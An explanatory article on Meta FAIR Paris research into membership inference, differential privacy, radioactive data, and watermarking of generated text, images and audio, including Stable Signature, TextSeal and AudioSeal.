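# Watermarking, radioactive data and privacy research at Meta FAIR Paris

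## What did the Paris team set out to trace, and what can a model reveal about its training data?

FAIR is Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Since about 2018, a group of researchers at its Paris office has studied how to tell whether an AI model was trained on a particular photograph or article, and whether a picture or voice clip came from a particular model. The answers matter to people who never agreed to have their data in a training set, and to platforms and governments that want AI content labeled.

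Much of the work came out of doctorates that Meta runs jointly with French public institutions, mostly Inria, the national research institute for computer science. Students work at both institutions and have supervisors at each. Alexandre Sablayrolles worked with Matthijs Douze and Hervé Jégou at FAIR and with Cordelia Schmid at Inria in Grenoble. Pierre Fernandez followed in 2021, advised by Douze and Jégou at FAIR and Teddy Furon at Inria in Rennes. In the acknowledgements of *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Fernandez (2025) thanks Sablayrolles for introducing him to watermarking during an internship and mentions that Jégou left midway through the doctorate. Tom Sander, whom Sablayrolles also advised for a time, did his doctorate between FAIR and the École polytechnique.

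The group published its theory of membership inference in 2019. In 2020 it introduced radioactive data, which is marked so that a test can later detect whether a model was trained on it. Work on private training followed in 2022, Stable Signature for image generators and a set of statistical tests for text watermarks in 2023, and AudioSeal for speech in 2024. Fernandez writes in his CV that he started the watermarking research at Meta and that the watermarking team grew from nobody to eight people in a year. Meta now offers the tools as Meta Seal, an open-source family for images, video, audio and text. FAIR is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, into which Alexandr Wang regrouped the company's AI work (Fortune, 2026).

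A watermark is a signal deliberately hidden in content so that people do not notice it but a matching detector can find it. A detector's false-positive rate is how often it reports a mark in content or a model that has none. For a test of whether an example was in the training data, it is how often the test flags examples that were not. The p-value of a result is the probability of getting one at least as strong if there were no mark. A p-value of 0.001 means that unmarked content would give such a result once in a thousand tries. White-box access to a model means having its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while black-box access means seeing only its outputs.

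### From a low loss to a probability

Membership inference means deciding from a trained model whether a given example was in its training data. Sometimes the answer alone reveals private information. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients who all have HIV. Anyone who confirms that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

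The usual clue that an example was in the training data is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's prediction is on that example. For an image classifier, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests membership. By 2019 there were two standard ways to use this clue. The cruder method was to guess "member" whenever the classifier got the label right. A more elaborate method used shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on data of known membership. A second classifier then learned how the shadow models' outputs on members differ from their outputs on other examples. Nobody had worked out the best possible attack, or whether an attacker with the model's weights could do better than one without them.

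Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived an answer from one assumption about training. Training is partly random, so the same data can lead to different weights. They assume that weights $\theta$ with a low total loss on the training data are more probable, according to an exact rule:

$$P(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i m_i\,\ell(\theta, z_i)\Big)$$

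Here $z_i$ are the candidate examples, $\ell$ is the loss, and $m_i$ is 1 if example $i$ was in the training set and 0 if it was not. The temperature $T$ represents the randomness of training. When $T$ is near zero, training almost certainly produces the best-fitting weights, and as $T$ rises, the resulting weights vary more.

Now single out one example, $z_1$, and suppose for the moment that the attacker knows the membership of all the others. If $z_1$ was absent, the weights $\theta$ have some probability $p(\theta)$ that depends only on the other examples. If $z_1$ was present, the rule multiplies $p(\theta)$ by $\exp(-\ell(\theta,z_1)/T)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities still add up to one. The scaling factor is an average over all the models that training without $z_1$ could have produced. Divide one probability by the other and $p(\theta)$ cancels. The logarithm of what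 is left is the score:

$$s = \frac{\tau(z_1) - \ell(\theta, z_1)}{T}$$

The term $\tau(z_1)$ is the example's typical loss under models trained without it (strictly, a soft minimum, which gives more weight to low losses). The score is this typical loss minus the example's loss under the model being tested, divided by the temperature. Adding the prior log-odds and applying the logistic function turns the score into a probability of membership. A real attacker doesn't know which other examples were in the training set, so the full formula averages this probability over the possible sets.

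Suppose the typical loss is 2.0, the loss under this model is 0.5, the temperature is 1 and half of all candidates are members. The score is then 1.5 and the probability of membership is 82%. At a temperature of 3, the same losses give a probability of 62%, because noisier training makes a low loss weaker evidence. If the two losses are equal, the attacker learns nothing and the probability stays at 50%.

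The weights appear in the score only through the model's loss on the example, $\ell(\theta, z_1)$, so an attacker who can get that loss doesn't need the weights themselves. The typical loss depends only on other models. Under this assumption, then, white-box access adds nothing to the optimal test. "Black-box" access here must include the probability that the model gives to the correct label, which is more than a service reveals if it returns only the label.

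The result relies on the exponential rule, but Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that ordinary training does not follow it. The rule fits a special training procedure whose steps shrink towards zero and whose noise has a specific form. Developers instead use stochastic gradient descent, which takes a finite number of finite-sized steps on random batches of data. For this method, Suri and colleagues derive a different optimal score with extra terms for the slope and curvature of the loss around the final weights, which nobody can compute from the model's outputs alone.

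They also based an attack on it. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, the attack identified 13.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, against 4.7% for LiRA, a leading black-box attack that trains many reference models. It was ahead by about a percentage point on one of two small image sets and slightly behind on the other. However, the attack requires knowledge of every other record in the training set and performs much worse without it. A black-box attack with the same knowledge still did worse, so the weights do seem to help. All the target models were tiny, at most a few layers deep. The 2019 theorem remains mathematically correct, but the claim that an auditor gains nothing from a real network's weights does not hold. These experiments leave open how large the gain would be on a big network.

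### One threshold or one per example

The typical loss is an average over every model that training might have produced. Nobody can compute that exactly, so Sablayrolles and colleagues approximated it. MALT, the version that needs less computation, uses one threshold for all examples and classifies any example whose loss falls below it as part of the training data. MAST uses a separate threshold for each example, which the attacker estimates by training several models on different subsets of the data and recording the example's loss under each.

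A per-example threshold helps because some examples are easy. A plain photograph of a truck will have a low loss whether or not it was in the training set, so MALT, which uses one global threshold, will tend to label it a member. In a toy problem, estimating the mean of 100 random points in 2,000 dimensions, the per-example threshold separated members from non-members clearly better than the global one.

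A third variant, MATT, works directly with the weights. It measures whether the target differs from a reference model in the direction that training on the example would have moved it. On a simple classifier for trucks and boats with 400 images, MATT was right 57.0% of the time and MALT 54.4%. This advantage may be consistent with the theorem, which already requires calibration for each example. To a first approximation, MATT's score equals the example's loss under the reference model minus its loss under the target, so the advantage plausibly comes from that calibration. With 6,000 images, both attacks were within two percentage points of guessing. MATT does not carry over to neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with quite different weights.

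The main tests on neural networks used images. In each test, half the images were members of the training set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. One test targeted a small network trained on 15,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Member" if the label is right | 69.4% |
| Shadow models | 73.9% |
| MALT | 77.1% |
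| MAST | 77.6% |

The first two figures come from earlier papers by other groups, so the comparison is not quite like for like. MAST required training 30 extra models and scored half a point higher than MALT. Sablayrolles and colleagues found that MAST's estimated thresholds were all close to a central value, and they left MAST out of the larger experiment.

That experiment used ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories, with half for training and half held out. Against ResNet-101, a standard deep network, MALT reached 90.4% when the training photographs were unaltered. Developers normally flip and crop images at random during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise exact pixels. With mild use of this technique, called data augmentation, MALT fell to 77.4%, and with the strongest to 68.0%. In that last setting, the crude rule of checking whether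 the network labelled a photograph correctly reached 65.4%. On VGG-16, another standard network, the two methods were half a point apart. MALT's 90.4% came from a network that had memorised a good deal, and most of MALT's lead over the crude rule disappears under the kind of training developers normally use.

Accuracy measured on equal numbers of members and non-members also overstates an attack's reliability when members are rarer. Suppose an attack is right 90% of the time on both groups, and one candidate in ten is a member. Among 100 candidates, it flags nine members and nine non-members, so half of its accusations are wrong. Jebreel and colleagues make this criticism of the whole literature. They could not grade the 2019 attack's reliability because its paper reported no false-positive rate.

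Later work supports the formula more than it supports MALT, and the half-point gain on CIFAR-10 seems to have understated the formula's value. In the Purchase-100 test of Suri and colleagues, a single loss threshold caught 0.97% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing. LiRA caught 4.7%. It also works without the target's weights, but it judges each example against other models, as MAST did. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) derives from the 2019 framework an attack that matches or beats LiRA and its rival RMIA with much less computation. It also shows that RMIA, at one particular setting, ranks examples in the same order as the new attack.

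### Training so that membership does not show

The 2019 paper also ties membership inference to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the trained model. The final weights have one probability if the example is in the training set and another if it is not. The logarithm of the ratio of the two must stay below a set number, epsilon ($\epsilon$), whatever the example and the rest of the data. The membership score is computed from the same ratio. Since the slope of the logistic function is never more than one quarter, the probability of membership can rise at most $\epsilon/4$ above the prior. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a prior of 50%, even an attacker who knows every other training example can be at most 50.25% sure that the example was used.

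Guarantees that strict lower accuracy considerably, and the team's later work on private training tried to limit the loss. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's contribution to every update and then adds random noise. It works best with enormous batches of data, so trial runs take a great deal of computation. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, noticed that once the noise level is above about 2, the privacy loss depends almost entirely on the total amount of noise over the whole training run. They could therefore shrink the batch and the noise together, search for good settings in smaller runs that behave similarly but are not themselves private, and then do one full private run. On ImageNet this cut the computation for each trial by a factor of 128, from four days on 32 processors to less than a day on one. The final model classified 39.2%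 of test images correctly at $\epsilon = 8$, where the best earlier result was 32.4%. This was a large improvement for private training from scratch, but the accuracy is still poor by ordinary standards. The guarantee at this setting also uses a slightly looser variant of the definition. The model may have some protection in practice, but the $\epsilon/4$ bound from 2019 does not establish any at $\epsilon = 8$, because it allows a probability above one.

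### Evidence that would convince a judge

An artist or newspaper that suspects a developer of using its work, by contrast, wants membership to be detectable. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that these attacks cannot provide the proof such a plaintiff needs, and that better attacks will not help. To convince a third party, the plaintiff must show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it would rarely accuse an innocent developer. Measuring that rate requires models trained by the same process without the disputed data. For a commercial model, nobody outside the company can do this, because they don't know the rest of the training set or the recipe, and retraining would cost too much even if they did.

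Running the test on other texts that were certainly not in the training set, such as articles from after the model's cutoff date, may not give its true false positive rate. The model may find newer articles harder to predict simply because they mention newer events. Even without such a difference, the measured rate can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that, when trained without the disputed text, has a loss on it of 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that flags a text as training data whenever the loss is below 0.5 would falsely flag the disputed text half the time, yet its measured error rate on the other texts would be zero.

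Another proposal is to compare a published text with drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text also changes the rest of the training data, and that a comparison with unpublished drafts cannot correct for this. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and a developer removed every passage of her books from the training data. The model would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to the rejected "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

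This seems right for closed models, and it holds however strong the attack is. Recent measurements on language models also show that attacks on single documents are weak. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA properly. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a random member ranks above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. Under typical training conditions, with one pass over the data, LiRA beat guessing but never reached 0.7, and it scored 0.553 on the billion-parameter model. LiRA did clearly better when training data was repeated. Training a smaller model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

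The missing comparison exists for one open model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late training stage of 50 billion tokens (word fragments) for OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose data and training order are public. They first formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched for subject area, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the new run. They compared the resulting model with the developer's released one, which was trained on neither document but otherwise on the same data. Comparing a document's likelihood under the two models is close to the 2019 score, with the typical loss measured on an actual model trained without the document. For documents that appeared once, the AUC was 0.767. At a 1% false-positive rate, though, the test identified only 3.8% of the documents used in training.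 If one document in ten had been used, about 70% of the documents it flagged would be false positives. Attacks derived from MALT, which use no reference model, had AUCs within 0.07 of guessing.

Part of the difficulty is a smaller version of the Harry Potter problem. Training on scientific papers also made the new model assign higher probability to similar papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted. This side effect was larger than the extra effect of inserting a particular paper.

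With a collection of 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting the training at the usual 5% significance level. It needed 14 pairs when the reference was a twin trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the public checkpoint from before the training stage. When papers were repeated in the training data, the test began to detect most of them somewhere between four and eight copies. These results come from one small model and depend on having a close reference model and comparable documents that were certainly left out of training, which a plaintiff against a closed model lacks.

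Jebreel and colleagues go further and call membership inference a weak privacy threat. They reviewed 13 influential attacks on classifiers, including the 2019 one, and found none that was both reliable and computationally light against an accurate model that was not overfitted. Their verdict is harsh partly because their thresholds are strict. They count any attack that trains two or more extra models as too computationally demanding. That much training would stop an outsider with few resources, but hardly a company auditing its own system. Their objection to tests in which half the examples come from the training data is harder to answer.

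Zhang and colleagues do describe ways for data owners to prove that a model trained on their data. One is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The others require the owner to act before publishing. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in each article, then later rank the model's loss on that number against its loss on every other number the newspaper could have drawn. If the developer never used the article, the true number has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the lowest 1%. The test requires no retraining. A watermark with a random key adds the same kind of randomness to the text itself.

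## Can marked data prove what a model was trained on?

The nine-digit number works as evidence because the newspaper draws it at random, so anyone can calculate how often a model that wasn't trained on it would favour it by chance. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) had already applied the same principle to image collections. An ordinary invisible watermark would not work, because a network learning to classify photographs ignores patterns that don't help it do so. The radioactive mark therefore differs from class to class, which makes the labels of the marked photographs slightly easier to predict, so the network learns the mark during ordinary training.

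### A secret direction for each class

An image classifier has two parts. The first converts an image into a list of numbers called features, which define a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. The second holds one vector per class and chooses the class whose vector best matches the features.

To mark a collection, the owner draws a random direction in this space for each class and keeps it secret. Using an existing classifier, the owner then adjusts the pixels of each picture so that its features move a little in the direction for its class. Let $\delta$ be the change to the pixels, $\Delta$ the resulting change in the features and $u$ the secret direction, a vector of length one. The adjustment makes this quantity as small as possible:

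$$\lambda_1\|\delta\| + \lambda_2\|\Delta\| - u\cdot\Delta$$

The last term rewards movement along $u$. The other two penalise large changes to the pixels and to the features as a whole, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. A fixed limit also caps the change to any single pixel. The procedure optimises the average result over random crops to allow for data augmentation. The labels stay correct, and the changes are invisible unless someone amplifies them.

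If a developer trains a new network on these pictures, its vector for trucks tilts towards the secret truck direction, because every marked truck has shifted that way. The new network's feature axes differ from those of the network used to mark the pictures, so the owner has to align the two before measuring the tilt. The owner runs unmarked pictures through both networks and uses linear regression to find the matrix that best converts one set of features into the other. This puts the new class vectors and the secret directions in the same coordinates.

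The owner then computes the cosine of the angle between each class vector and its secret direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the network was not trained on marked data, the secret direction is independent of the class vector, and in $d$ dimensions the cosine has mean zero and variance $1/d$. With 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.044, so even a cosine of 0.2 is 4.5 standard deviations from zero and has a p-value of about 2.5 in a million.

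Fisher's method combines the p-values from all $k$ classes by summing $-2\ln p$ and comparing the total with a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. Weak evidence from many classes can quickly add up to strong evidence. If each of a hundred classes has a p-value of 0.2, the combined p-value is about one in ten million.

These probabilities come from the owner's random draw, so they hold whatever training recipe or other data the developer used. The owner therefore doesn't need a copy of the model trained without their data. Zhang and colleagues found that membership inference needs such a copy but lacks one. As a check, Sablayrolles and colleagues ran the test on two public networks that had not been trained on marked data and got p-values of 0.15 and 0.51.

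For the main experiments they marked part of ImageNet with one network, ResNet-18, and trained other architectures on it from scratch.

| Network | p-value, 1% of images marked | p-value, 2% marked |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | $10^{-6.9}$ | $10^{-12.3}$ |
| DenseNet-121 | $10^{-5.4}$ | $10^{-11.6}$ |
| VGG-16 | $10^{-2.1}$ | $10^{-4.5}$ |

One percent is about 12,800 photographs, and marking that many did not noticeably change the accuracy of a ResNet-18. The paper's abstract gives p-values below $10^{-4}$ at 1%, but the p-value for VGG-16 was about 0.007. Results were also weaker when the owner's network was trained on ImageNet but the collection consisted of photographs of places. In that case, 10% of the images had to be marked to get a p-value of 0.0005.

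Without the weights, the owner can compare the model's loss on marked and unmarked pictures, but this needed about 20% of the training set to be marked. If the service returns a probability for every class, the owner can instead train a copy on those probabilities and inspect the copy's weights. This needed only about 2% of the training set to be marked.

Sablayrolles and colleagues called the method a proof of concept. They claimed that it works across different architectures and when the developer training the model doesn't know about the mark. They made no such claim for a developer who looks for the mark, and expected that analyzing the feature space would probably reveal the secret directions. The method also ties each mark to a class label, and language models aren't trained on such labels.

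### Counting green words

For text, the team found that a watermark designed for another purpose could serve as the mark. Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which a standard formula turns into a probability. The green-list watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, feeds a secret key and the last few tokens (the window) into a random number generator. The generator puts a fixed share of the vocabulary, often a quarter, on a green list, and the software adds a constant to the score of every green token.

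With a constant of 3, a green token becomes about 20 times more probable relative to the others. If the green tokens together had 25% of the probability, they now have 87%. Where only one continuation makes sense, the boost changes almost nothing, so predictable text carries a weak mark. The list of green tokens changes with every new window, so the text doesn't obviously overuse particular words.

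Detection requires the key but not the model. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) stress this in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* because a platform may need to check text at internet scale. The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If it finds 80 in a text of 200 tokens, where chance would give 50, the exact binomial probability of 80 or more is 2.2 in a million. The usual shortcut, a normal approximation, gives 0.5 in a million, which makes the evidence look four times stronger than it is.

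*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) showed that this mattered in practice. Earlier papers had checked for false positives on about 500 texts, far too few to verify a rate of one in a million. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys each, which gave a million results on unmarked text. With the normal approximation, the false positive rate was much higher than the theoretical rate.

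Exact probabilities closed only part of the gap between the measured and calculated rates, because texts contain repetition. One unmarked article about a genus of insects got a p-value of $10^{-21}$ because it included a list in which the same few characters kept recurring. The same window followed by the same token always gives the same result, so counting it again adds no evidence. When each combination of window and token was counted only once, the measured rates matched the calculated ones, except that they were slightly too high when the watermark used no window.

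### Models that pick up the watermark

Careful counting matters more when testing a model. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-chat-7B to generate 100,000 watermarked instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens in total. They mixed these with unmarked pairs in various proportions and fine-tuned an older model, Llama-7B, on the mixtures.

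Simply running the watermark detector on the new model's output hardly works. The green lists for different windows are unrelated, so a model can learn only that certain tokens tended to follow certain windows, not a general preference for green tokens. Most of its output doesn't contain those windows.

If the weights are available, the "reading mode" avoids this problem. The tester feeds watermarked text through the suspect model, records the model's most probable next token at each position, and checks whether that token is on the green list for the window in the text. Every position has a window that the watermark could have influenced, and the tester can score hundreds of thousands of them. If only the outputs are available, the tester prompts the suspect model with watermarked instructions and scores only the tokens whose window also occurs in the provider's watermarked text.

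| Access to the suspect model | Provider has the actual training texts | Provider has only similar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% watermarked: p below $10^{-30}$ | 5% watermarked: p below $10^{-5}$ |
| Outputs only | 1% watermarked: p below $10^{-10}$ | about 10% watermarked: p below $10^{-5}$ |

The bottom right cell is the most realistic case, since a developer who copies a chatbot will usually use other accounts to hide their identity. In that case, the test used about 1.5 million tokens of output, on the order of ten thousand queries.

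Adding up so many weak signals is valid only if they are independent. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) set the same condition for tests for copied models in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*. Counting each combination once is not enough here, because the prompts contain watermarked text and any language model tends to repeat phrases from its prompt, including the green ones. Sander and colleagues therefore also skip every window that has already appeared in the model's context. Without this second rule, the outputs-only test wrongly flagged models that had never seen watermarked data, with an average p-value below $10^{-30}$. With the rule, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give for such models.

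Some watermarks make the reading mode invalid even with both rules. WaterMax, for example, generates several ordinary versions of a text and keeps the one that scores best. Any similar model might have chosen the same tokens, so a model that was never trained on the text will still predict too many of them, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out. The test needs a watermark that acts on each token separately.

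Shorter windows leave a much stronger trace. After fine-tuning entirely on watermarked text, the outputs-only test gave a p-value of $10^{-43.7}$ with a window of one token, $10^{-10.2}$ with two and $10^{-1.4}$ with four. Short windows recur often, so the model is trained on the same bias many times. But Fernandez and colleagues had found that short windows also make the generated text repetitive. A second round of fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace in a model whose training data was 10% watermarked. The p-value rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$ in a test with access to the model's weights.

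A low p-value doesn't establish intent. Sander and colleagues note that crowdworkers sometimes use chatbots to write the examples a developer pays them for. The test would correctly detect watermarked text in that developer's data, but the developer may not have known it was there.

### Leaked exam questions

Human-written text, such as a newspaper's articles or a test designer's questions, carries no watermark until someone rewrites it with one. Rewriting is acceptable for exam questions because their wording matters less than their content. Developers compare language models on public question sets called benchmarks, and a model that has seen the questions in training gets an inflated score. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had a Llama model reword three benchmarks with a strong green-list watermark. Existing models scored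 about the same on the new wording, with some discrepancies on one benchmark. The team then trained billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens and inserted the questions and answers into the training data a set number of times.

| Copies in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 4 | $10^{-3.0}$, score +4.3 | $10^{-1.2}$, score +3.1 | $10^{-5.7}$, score +5.1 |
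| 8 | $10^{-5.5}$, score +9.5 | $10^{-4.5}$, score +9.9 | below $10^{-12}$, score +10.2 |

Detection gets stronger the more a model's score rises from training on the benchmark, which is what benchmark organisers need. On ARC-Challenge, the smallest of the three benchmarks at 64,000 tokens, the test did not detect training that raised the score by three percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level.

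Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model never trained on the questions. That probability also depends on how common it is for models to have trained on them, just as the reliability of membership inference depends on how rare members are. An organiser who screens many models therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one who has reason to suspect a particular model.

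The radioactivity test did less well in an outside comparison. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a rival test also based on watermarked rewordings, inserted benchmarks four times into a corpus of 2 billion tokens. The radioactivity test missed the contamination, with p-values of 0.61 and 0.13, while STAMP detected it. Much of the difference may be due to the weaker watermark in that experiment, which added 2 to the green scores where Sander and colleagues had added 4. Detection at such low exposure seems to require a strong watermark, which is harder to fit into technical questions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model made some mathematics questions incoherent when rewording them, and a larger one fixed only some of these failures.

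The test also loses power if the suspect model splits text into different tokens than the watermarking model does, because only tokens in both vocabularies count. A developer who wants to cheat can evade the test by rewording the questions or computing the training loss only on the answers, so the method is mainly useful for catching accidental training on the questions.

### Copied reasoning

Companies that sell access to a language model worry about deliberate copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", often including the teacher's written reasoning. Most providers also prefer not to shift their model's probabilities with a green list. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this shift with a watermark based on a scheme by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner. The key and the window determine a pseudorandom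 number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate token $v$. The software then picks the token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the token's probability.

Averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps exactly its original probability of being chosen. But the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, which a detector with the key can recompute. With a single key, the same question would always produce the same answer, so TextSeal uses two keys and picks one at random for each token. By default, it picks the second key 10% of the time.

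To test distillation, the team had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve mathematics problems and trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on 2,352 of its watermarked solutions. The student still learned from the watermarked text, and its score on a standard set of school problems rose from 64.5% to 79.9%. The reading-mode test detected the watermark's trace in the student with a p-value of $3.7 \times 10^{-110}$. However, the conditions were the most favourable possible, because the testers had the student's weights, knew exactly which texts it had trained on, and had watermarked all of them. A company that suspects a competitor's closed model of training on its outputs has none of these advantages.

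Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) address the closed case in *Watermark Basins*. They collect the suspect's answers to new problems and calculate how the weights of a small public model would have to change to make those answers more probable. They do the same with answers the teacher writes under its real key and under many decoy keys that it never used publicly. Then they remove the changes that unwatermarked models have in common and measure how closely the suspect's remaining change matches the change for each key. If the real key ranks first among 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. The p-value is exact because the provider drew the real key in the same way as the decoys.

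The team tested this method on 1,200 student models whose teacher had the TextSeal watermark, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a window of one token, it detected 79% of them, against 29% for the 2024 outputs-only test. With a window of three tokens, as in the *TextSeal* experiments, it detected 45%, against 1.3% for the older test. Detection still worked as well after the student was compressed or trained further by reinforcement learning. Further training on clean text weakened it, although someone with access to the student's weights could still find the trace.

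A copier might also reword the teacher's answers before training. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrasing by a language model removes almost every watermark of this type from the text, which would presumably leave little for a student to inherit. The new method improves on TextSeal's detection in unaltered text by blending its two keys into one. In TextSeal, each token came from one of the two keys, and the detector had no record of which, so it had to average two scores, one of them pure noise. With the variety of answers held equal, the change raised the detection rate for 100-token answers by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

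Other researchers have extended radioactivity to student models that never see the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student learns only from the scores that another model gives its answers. Slight biases in those scores leave a detectable pattern in the form of the student's answers and its choice of solution strategy.

According to Sander and colleagues, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark their chatbots' text. More companies can therefore test whether a competitor trained a model on their chatbot's output. As watermarked text spreads across the web, developers who never copied anyone will also train on more of it, and a test that can detect watermarked text when it makes up only 1% of the training data may flag some of them.

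## How are generated images and voices marked, and how well do the marks last?

A text watermark has to be carried by the choice of words. Images and recordings leave more room for a watermark, because people don't notice small changes to pixels or sound waves. Most image watermarks are post-hoc, meaning that software adds them to a finished image, whatever made it. A watermark carries a string of bits called its payload, which can be a code for a model or a user, for example. Bit accuracy is the share of those bits that the detector reads correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

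Post-hoc marks offer little protection once a company publishes a model's weights. The original open release of the image generator Stable Diffusion added its watermark in a separate step, which users could disable by changing one line of code. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed an in-model watermark instead. The developer changes the generator's weights so that every image it makes contains the mark, with no separate step to disable.

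### Building the mark into the generator

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. It first produces a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. A second network, the decoder, then turns the latent into pixels. Stable Signature changes only the decoder.

The developer first trains two other networks together. An embedder hides 48 random bits in a photograph as a faint pattern, and an extractor reads them back. Before the extractor sees the photograph, software randomly crops, compresses or otherwise edits it, so the extractor learns to read bits from altered images. The developer then discards the embedder and freezes the extractor.

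Next, the developer chooses a fixed string of 48 bits, the signature, and fine-tunes the decoder to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

The message loss $\mathcal{L}_m$ is high when the extractor reads the wrong bits from the decoder's picture. The image loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ is high when the picture looks different from the original decoder's version, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The fine-tuning takes about a minute on one processor and uses fewer than 500 images. After that, every picture from the decoder carries the signature. This stage needs no random edits, because the frozen extractor only responds to patterns that already survive them. The changes fall mostly on textured areas, where the eye is least sensitive, and a standard measure of image quality barely changed.

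The scheme works only if users can't get an unmarked decoder that fits the same model. A developer can ensure this by never releasing one. But the decoder in the team's experiments was a modified copy of a public one that open-source generators also use, so a user of that model could simply have put the public version back.

### How many bits have to match

To test a picture, the developer runs the extractor and counts how many of the 48 bits match the signature. On an unmarked picture, each bit should match with probability one half, like a coin toss. If the test requires at least 41 matches, the probability of a false alarm is

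$$P(M \ge 41) = \sum_{k=41}^{48} \binom{48}{k}\, 2^{-48} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

That is about 310 false alarms per billion unmarked images. Requiring only 40 matches would raise the number to about 1,650, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate below one in a million.

The calculation is valid only if the bits behave like independent coin tosses. At first, the extractor produced certain values more often than others on ordinary photographs, and some bits were correlated. Fernandez and colleagues added a final transformation that removes both effects. One of the post-hoc methods they compared had slightly higher bit accuracy after edits, but its bits were not independent, so its false-positive rate can't be calculated this way.

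When set to wrongly flag fewer than one real image in a million, the test detected more than 90% of generated images that had been cropped to a tenth of their area. At one in a billion, it detected 84% of these and 99% of unaltered generated images. It also detected 65% of generated images that had been cropped to half their area, then changed in brightness and compressed. The best forensic detector that Fernandez and colleagues knew of, which looks for traces that generators leave by accident, detected about half of generated images while wrongly flagging one real image in a hundred.

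Heavy JPEG compression made the mark harder to read. At quality 50, bit accuracy was 88%, or about 42 of 48 bits. With a threshold of 41, the test would presumably miss a fair number of those pictures.

A developer can also give each customer a decoder with a different signature and trace a picture to whoever made it. Comparing a picture with 1,000 signatures makes a chance match more likely, so the threshold has to rise to 44. With 100,000 customers, the method identified the right one for 98% of unaltered pictures and 40% of heavily edited ones. These figures are extrapolated from 1,000 real models, and no picture in the test was attributed to the wrong customer.

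### Finding a cloned voice within a recording

A forger may change only a few words of a genuine recording, so a speech watermark should show which part is synthetic. WavMark, the strongest earlier system, hides its message in one-second blocks. Its detector has to look for the start of a block every twentieth of a second, and it searches the whole recording when the audio is unmarked, as most audio on a social media platform is.

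*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, a post-hoc watermarking method that avoids the search. It uses two networks trained together. The generator produces a quiet sound wave to add to the speech. The detector estimates the probability that each audio sample is marked, at 16,000 samples per second.

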